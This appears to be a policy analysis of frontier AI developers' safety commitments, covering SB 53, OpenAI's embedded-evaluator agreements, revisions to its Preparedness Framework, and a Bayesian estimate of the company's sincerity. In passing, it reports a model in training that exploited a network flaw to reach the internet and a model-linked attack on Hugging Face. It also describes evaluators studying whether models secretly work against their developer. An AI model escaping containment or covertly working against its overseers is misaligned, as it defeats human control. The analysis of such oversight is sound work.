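Some legal limits still apply to what a company says in a voluntary document. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The suit against OpenAI relies on older rules against deceptive business practices. If California wins, developers will have less to gain from keeping detailed promises out of the compliance document, but they may also make fewer promises overall.

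As a remedy, Gallagher proposes taking the writing of standards away from the companies. In accounting, a nonprofit board writes the rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a company can't lower the standard its auditor checks it against.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and can look for problems the developer has not mentioned. Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026 that every leading developer admit such evaluators with employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies that calls for internal controls and outside audits.

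METR said in October that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI announced agreements with four research groups on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and a longer account by thezvi describe the agreements' terms, which differ by group.

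| Group | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, for six people over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
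| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Only one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety documents | Six weeks; it may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

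Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This helps readers, because repeated refusals on one subject would suggest a problem.

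Critics said this was far from employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee would have to make any complaint with the company's knowledge.

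Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Anyone can check this criticism against the published terms, which matters because recently fired employees may have a grievance. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, colleagues may now be more cautious with evaluators, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to evaluators.

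OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the groups were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The agreements fall short of what Altman promised, but that doesn't show he never meant it. OpenAI had about nine weeks to negotiate access to material that thieves would pay a great deal for, and it calls this a first phase. A worse sign is that its announcement cited the White House Accord and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which may mean the company prefers to be judged against the weaker promise.

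Short and Toffel's results suggest another reason for caution, because commitments made under threat were less likely to last. OpenAI made these agreements after receiving a subpoena from California in October. thezvi thought nobody had forced the company to do anything, while ITPro thought political pressure had. If ITPro is right, the access may shrink once the pressure eases.

What the assessments cover matters more for detecting decoupling than the lack of access to Slack. thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. They will study how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors work, so they are better placed to find means-ends decoupling than policy-practice decoupling. The closest thing to an exception is a follow-on study that Transluce hopes to do in early 2027, which would include information on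 how test results affect release decisions.

### Anthropic's evaluators by the same measures

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants a law requiring every developer to do so. Anthropic's pledge uses the same standard as Altman's, employee-like access, so the same questions remain open even though the evaluators have started work: whether they choose whom they interview, whether they can read internal messages, how long they stay, and who can remove parts of their reports.

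Anthropic has an advantage over OpenAI in who approves outside reviewers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers of its risk reports, while Mother Jones reports that OpenAI itself often approves each member of an evaluator's team. But the trustees are part of Anthropic's own governance, so they are only partly independent.

Outside researchers have also published findings that are awkward for Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much the company's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models, which alarmed some people in the field. A developer that gives evaluators access and lets them publish such a report is more credible than one whose evaluators publish only praise. But a report on the speed of research provides little evidence about whether Anthropic kept to its safety policy.

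### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector checking whether a company follows its own safety policy should start with a release decision and work backwards. For each release, the inspector would need the test results and the dates staff received them, the safeguards in place at release, the name of the approver, and any written objections. A result that arrived after the approval would show that the test had played no part in the decision. The inspector would also need a list of every exception the company had made to its own rules, since a policy can remain strict on paper while managers routinely waive it.

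An inspector's chance of finding breaches depends more on who chooses the records than on how many the inspector reads. Suppose a developer breaks its policy in 5 per cent of several hundred internal decisions. An inspector who reads the records of 20 decisions picked at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one who reads 60 has about a 95 per cent chance. If the company picks the records, the inspector could read 200 and find nothing. Major releases are rare enough that an inspector could examine all of them.

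The inspector would also need to talk privately with staff, because records don't show whether managers discouraged someone from writing down an objection. Employees would need legal protection for those conversations. SB 53 could provide it if legislators added approved inspectors to the people staff may report to.

Inspectors need enough time, too. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were overconfident.

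Finally, the inspector needs to be able to report to someone who can act. Even with full access, an evaluator that can send its findings only to the developer is in the same position as the developer's own safety team. If the evaluator had the right to report a suspected breach to the attorney general without asking the company first, it would be closer to the nuclear industry's institute, whose assessments the regulator could act on.

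## Combining the clues in one case: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's embedded evaluators will not check whether the company follows its Preparedness Framework, so outsiders still have to judge from weak clues. Bayes' rule can combine these clues into one estimate, but the estimate will be wrong if a reader treats clues that share a cause as independent.

### From the beta to version 2

OpenAI published the beta version on 18 December 2023. It covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and improve itself without human help. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each area, both without and with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. OpenAI (2023) called its definitions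 of the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule on releases in an update for the Paris summit. On 15 April it replaced the rule.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the rating with safeguards is medium or lower | Highly capable models allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
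| Persuasion | Tracked | Handled outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Studied, with no threshold |
| Model that can survive and copy itself unaided | Critical | Studied, with no threshold |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical in AI research | Can do research alone, such as finding a way to halve the computing power needed | Outperforms human researchers, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |
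| Testing | Throughout training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before deployment, and earlier if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |

The beta rated a model's risk after safeguards, so a model that knew how to make a weapon could still qualify for release if it reliably refused to help. Fortune (2025) summarised the old rule as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The more important change is that version 2 dropped the requirement for staff to repeat the evaluations on the protected model and get a medium rating. The Safety Advisory Group instead judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

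OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, although two months earlier it had described medium as the ceiling for releases. The explanation is still defensible, since the boundary that mattered was between medium and high, and version 2 keeps a High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on an online forum, found the new structure more sensible but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

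OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would rely on its usage policies and investigations of misuse instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society as a whole has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI.

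OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for AI research, which postpones any duty to halt, but lowered the one for cybersecurity. Astra might not have been designated Critical if the cybersecurity threshold had still required a model to exploit flaws in all software. A company that only wanted to avoid halting would hardly have lowered that threshold.

### The clause on rivals

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that adjusting its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show this.

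The last condition requires less of OpenAI when the rival's standards are lower. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards OpenAI keeps will be more protective. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet after a rival's release, because the danger already exists and one more model adds less to it.

The duty to announce an adjustment is a real restraint, but OpenAI may not always need the clause. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not attach the same conditions to that decision. OpenAI's August 2026 posts about Astra do not mention the clause. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, although outsiders don't know whether any rival's model would have allowed the company to use it.

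### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the gravest risks. On 18 August, it announced a rewrite of the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were by then approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023.

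OpenAI had apparently not published the new text by early December. When it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its list of safety posts, *Safety*, has no new framework among the entries from 7 October to 9 November.

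OpenAI's posts give some idea of what the new text may contain. In September the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. It also says OpenAI believes in training frontier models without live internet access. If OpenAI writes these practices into the framework as requirements, the new version will restrict training much more than version 2 does.

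But in September OpenAI also called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under version 2 the group receives a report on every covered model. The difference may only be loose wording in a blog post, but it is worth checking when the new text appears.

OpenAI is also considering a different kind of threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November in which the company favoured limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An exact figure would leave less room for argument than a phrase like "hardened targets". However, perplexity would measure general ability rather than any particular danger, and only OpenAI could measure it on its unreleased models.

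### Clues that share a cause

Suppose a developer loosens its framework, shortens its tests and interprets an awkward clause in its own favour. Suppose also that 60 per cent of insincere firms and 30 per cent of sincere ones do each of these things, so each clue is twice as likely to appear if the firm is insincere.

If the clues are independent, 21.6 per cent of insincere firms (0.6³) and 2.7 per cent of sincere ones (0.3³) will show all three, so an insincere firm is eight times as likely to do so. Someone who started with even odds and then saw all three clues should put the odds that the firm is insincere at 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

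Now suppose that all three clues come from commercial pressure. Sixty per cent of insincere firms and 30 per cent of sincere ones give in to it, and any firm that gives in does all three things. Once the first clue is known, the other two add no evidence. The odds of insincerity are 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Multiplying the ratios would count the same cause three times.

The general rule for two clues, A and B, is

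ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among firms that already show A

Most related clues fall between these extremes. A reader who has seen a developer loosen its framework should be less surprised when the developer also interprets the framework loosely, but may still learn something from that interpretation.

Several reports of one event also count as one clue. Fortune's article, thezvi's criticism and the Oxford count of weakened commitments all concern the April 2025 text, so they help a reader judge how bad that clue is but are not three separate clues. Likewise, OpenAI's descriptions of its reaction to the Hugging Face attack, in at least half a dozen posts, count as one clue.

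### Clues for and against OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. In its November essay, the company said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

In the table, "insincere" means that OpenAI does not intend to follow its framework when that would be expensive. A ratio above 1 is evidence of sincerity. The adjusted ratio accounts for overlap with clues higher in the table that point the same way. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often sincere and insincere developers do these things.

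| Clue | Ratio alone | Adjusted ratio | Reason for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said after a few days of tests that Astra might be Critical | 2 | 2 | An insincere company could have asked for more tests, but OpenAI also needed to look careful |
| Stopped training in September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | 1.5 | 1.2 | Both were costly, but so would another breach have been |
| Pays for continuous monitoring | 1.5 | 1.1 | Even an indifferent company would want some protection |
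| Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework appeared to require | 0.5 | 0.5 | A sincere company would more often have taken the stricter reading |
| Weakened far more commitments than it strengthened in April 2025 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Some changes corrected a clumsy first attempt |
| Gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised | 0.7 | 0.8 | Access to secrets is hard to negotiate in nine weeks |
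| Had not published the rewritten framework by December | 0.8 | 0.9 | Good rules take time to write |

The favourable clues are related because they all followed the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had to repair its systems and its reputation. Commercial pressure may be a common cause of the unfavourable ones. The Decoder noted that the April 2025 version appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

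The table omits clues with a ratio close to 1, such as the disputed break-up of the preparedness team. It also omits Altman's remark that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), because a chief executive would say that whether or not it was true.

The adjusted ratios multiply to 0.76, which lowers a 50 per cent estimate that OpenAI is sincere to 43 per cent. The unadjusted ratios multiply to 0.88, which lowers it to 47 per cent. The adjustment changes the total little because it weakens the evidence on both sides, but it matters more to someone who considers only one side. The four unfavourable ratios alone would lower the estimate to 16 per cent without the adjustment and 22 per cent with it, while the favourable ones alone would raise it to 82 per cent without the adjustment and 73 per cent with it.

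The estimate also depends heavily on the ratio for Astra. A reader who thinks OpenAI gained so much from the publicity that the ratio should be 1.2 would get 31 per cent instead of 43. A ratio of 3 would give 53 per cent.

### The starting estimate

The next table applies the adjusted ratios to three different starting estimates.

| Estimate before any clue | After the favourable clues only | After the unfavourable clues only | After all the clues |
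|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 7% | 16% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% | 43% |
| 80% | 91% | 54% | 75% |

Together, the seven clues shift each reader's estimate by at most seven percentage points, but the readers began 60 points apart. Most of their disagreement about OpenAI therefore comes from what they expected of companies in general, or of OpenAI before it wrote the framework.

The pay plans that Westphal and Zajac studied give a rough starting estimate of how many companies are sincere, since companies used about 48 per cent of them. The share of sincere companies may have been higher, because a company can neglect a plan it meant to use.

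A reader could instead start from OpenAI's own record, such as its broken promise of computing power for a safety team. That is reasonable, but they would then need to leave the promise out of the clues to avoid counting it twice.

### A company that is sincere but unable

The calculation so far assumes that a sincere company can keep its promises. But OpenAI may have meant its promises and lacked the knowledge or staff to keep them. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

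Inability explains several of the unfavourable clues. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and a company still learning how to contain its models will struggle to write rules for containing them. Inability explains the weakened commitments and the limits on evaluators less well. Suppose the unfavourable clues are 0.75 times as likely from a sincere but unable company as from an insincere one, compared with about 0.29 times for a sincere and able company. The favourable clues are equally likely from both kinds of sincere company, since pausing work takes more willingness than skill.

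| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Likelihood of all the clues, relative to an insincere company | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and able | 25% | 0.76 | 16% |
| Sincere but unable | 25% | 1.98 | 42% |
| Insincere | 50% | 1 | 42% |

The probability that OpenAI is sincere rises from 43 to 58 per cent, with the same clues and 50 per cent starting estimate. Leaving out the third hypothesis made every failure look more like bad faith than it was. But the probability that OpenAI is both willing and able to follow its framework is only 16 per cent, which matters more to anyone relying on the framework.

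The September escape lowers that probability further. In August OpenAI described new controls meant to ensure that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised access to the internet. A month later a model got out through a faulty setting. OpenAI had nothing to gain from leaving the fault in place, so the escape looks like incompetence or bad luck. If sincere and able companies suffered such an escape a quarter as often as the other two kinds, the probability that OpenAI is sincere and able would fall to about 5 per cent, and the probability of each of the other two would rise to about 48 per cent.

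The rewritten framework should help separate those two. A company that had been unable to meet its old commitments could define a Critical standard, admit which parts it can't yet meet, and give dates for meeting them. An insincere company would be more likely to write a standard that matched what it already did. Suppose 60 per cent of sincere companies and 20 per cent of insincere ones would publish such admissions and dates. Publishing them would raise the 58 per cent estimate to about 81, and a new text without them would lower it to about 41. It is better to settle on figures like these before OpenAI publishes, because afterwards readers can easily choose ratios that support the verdict they already hold.
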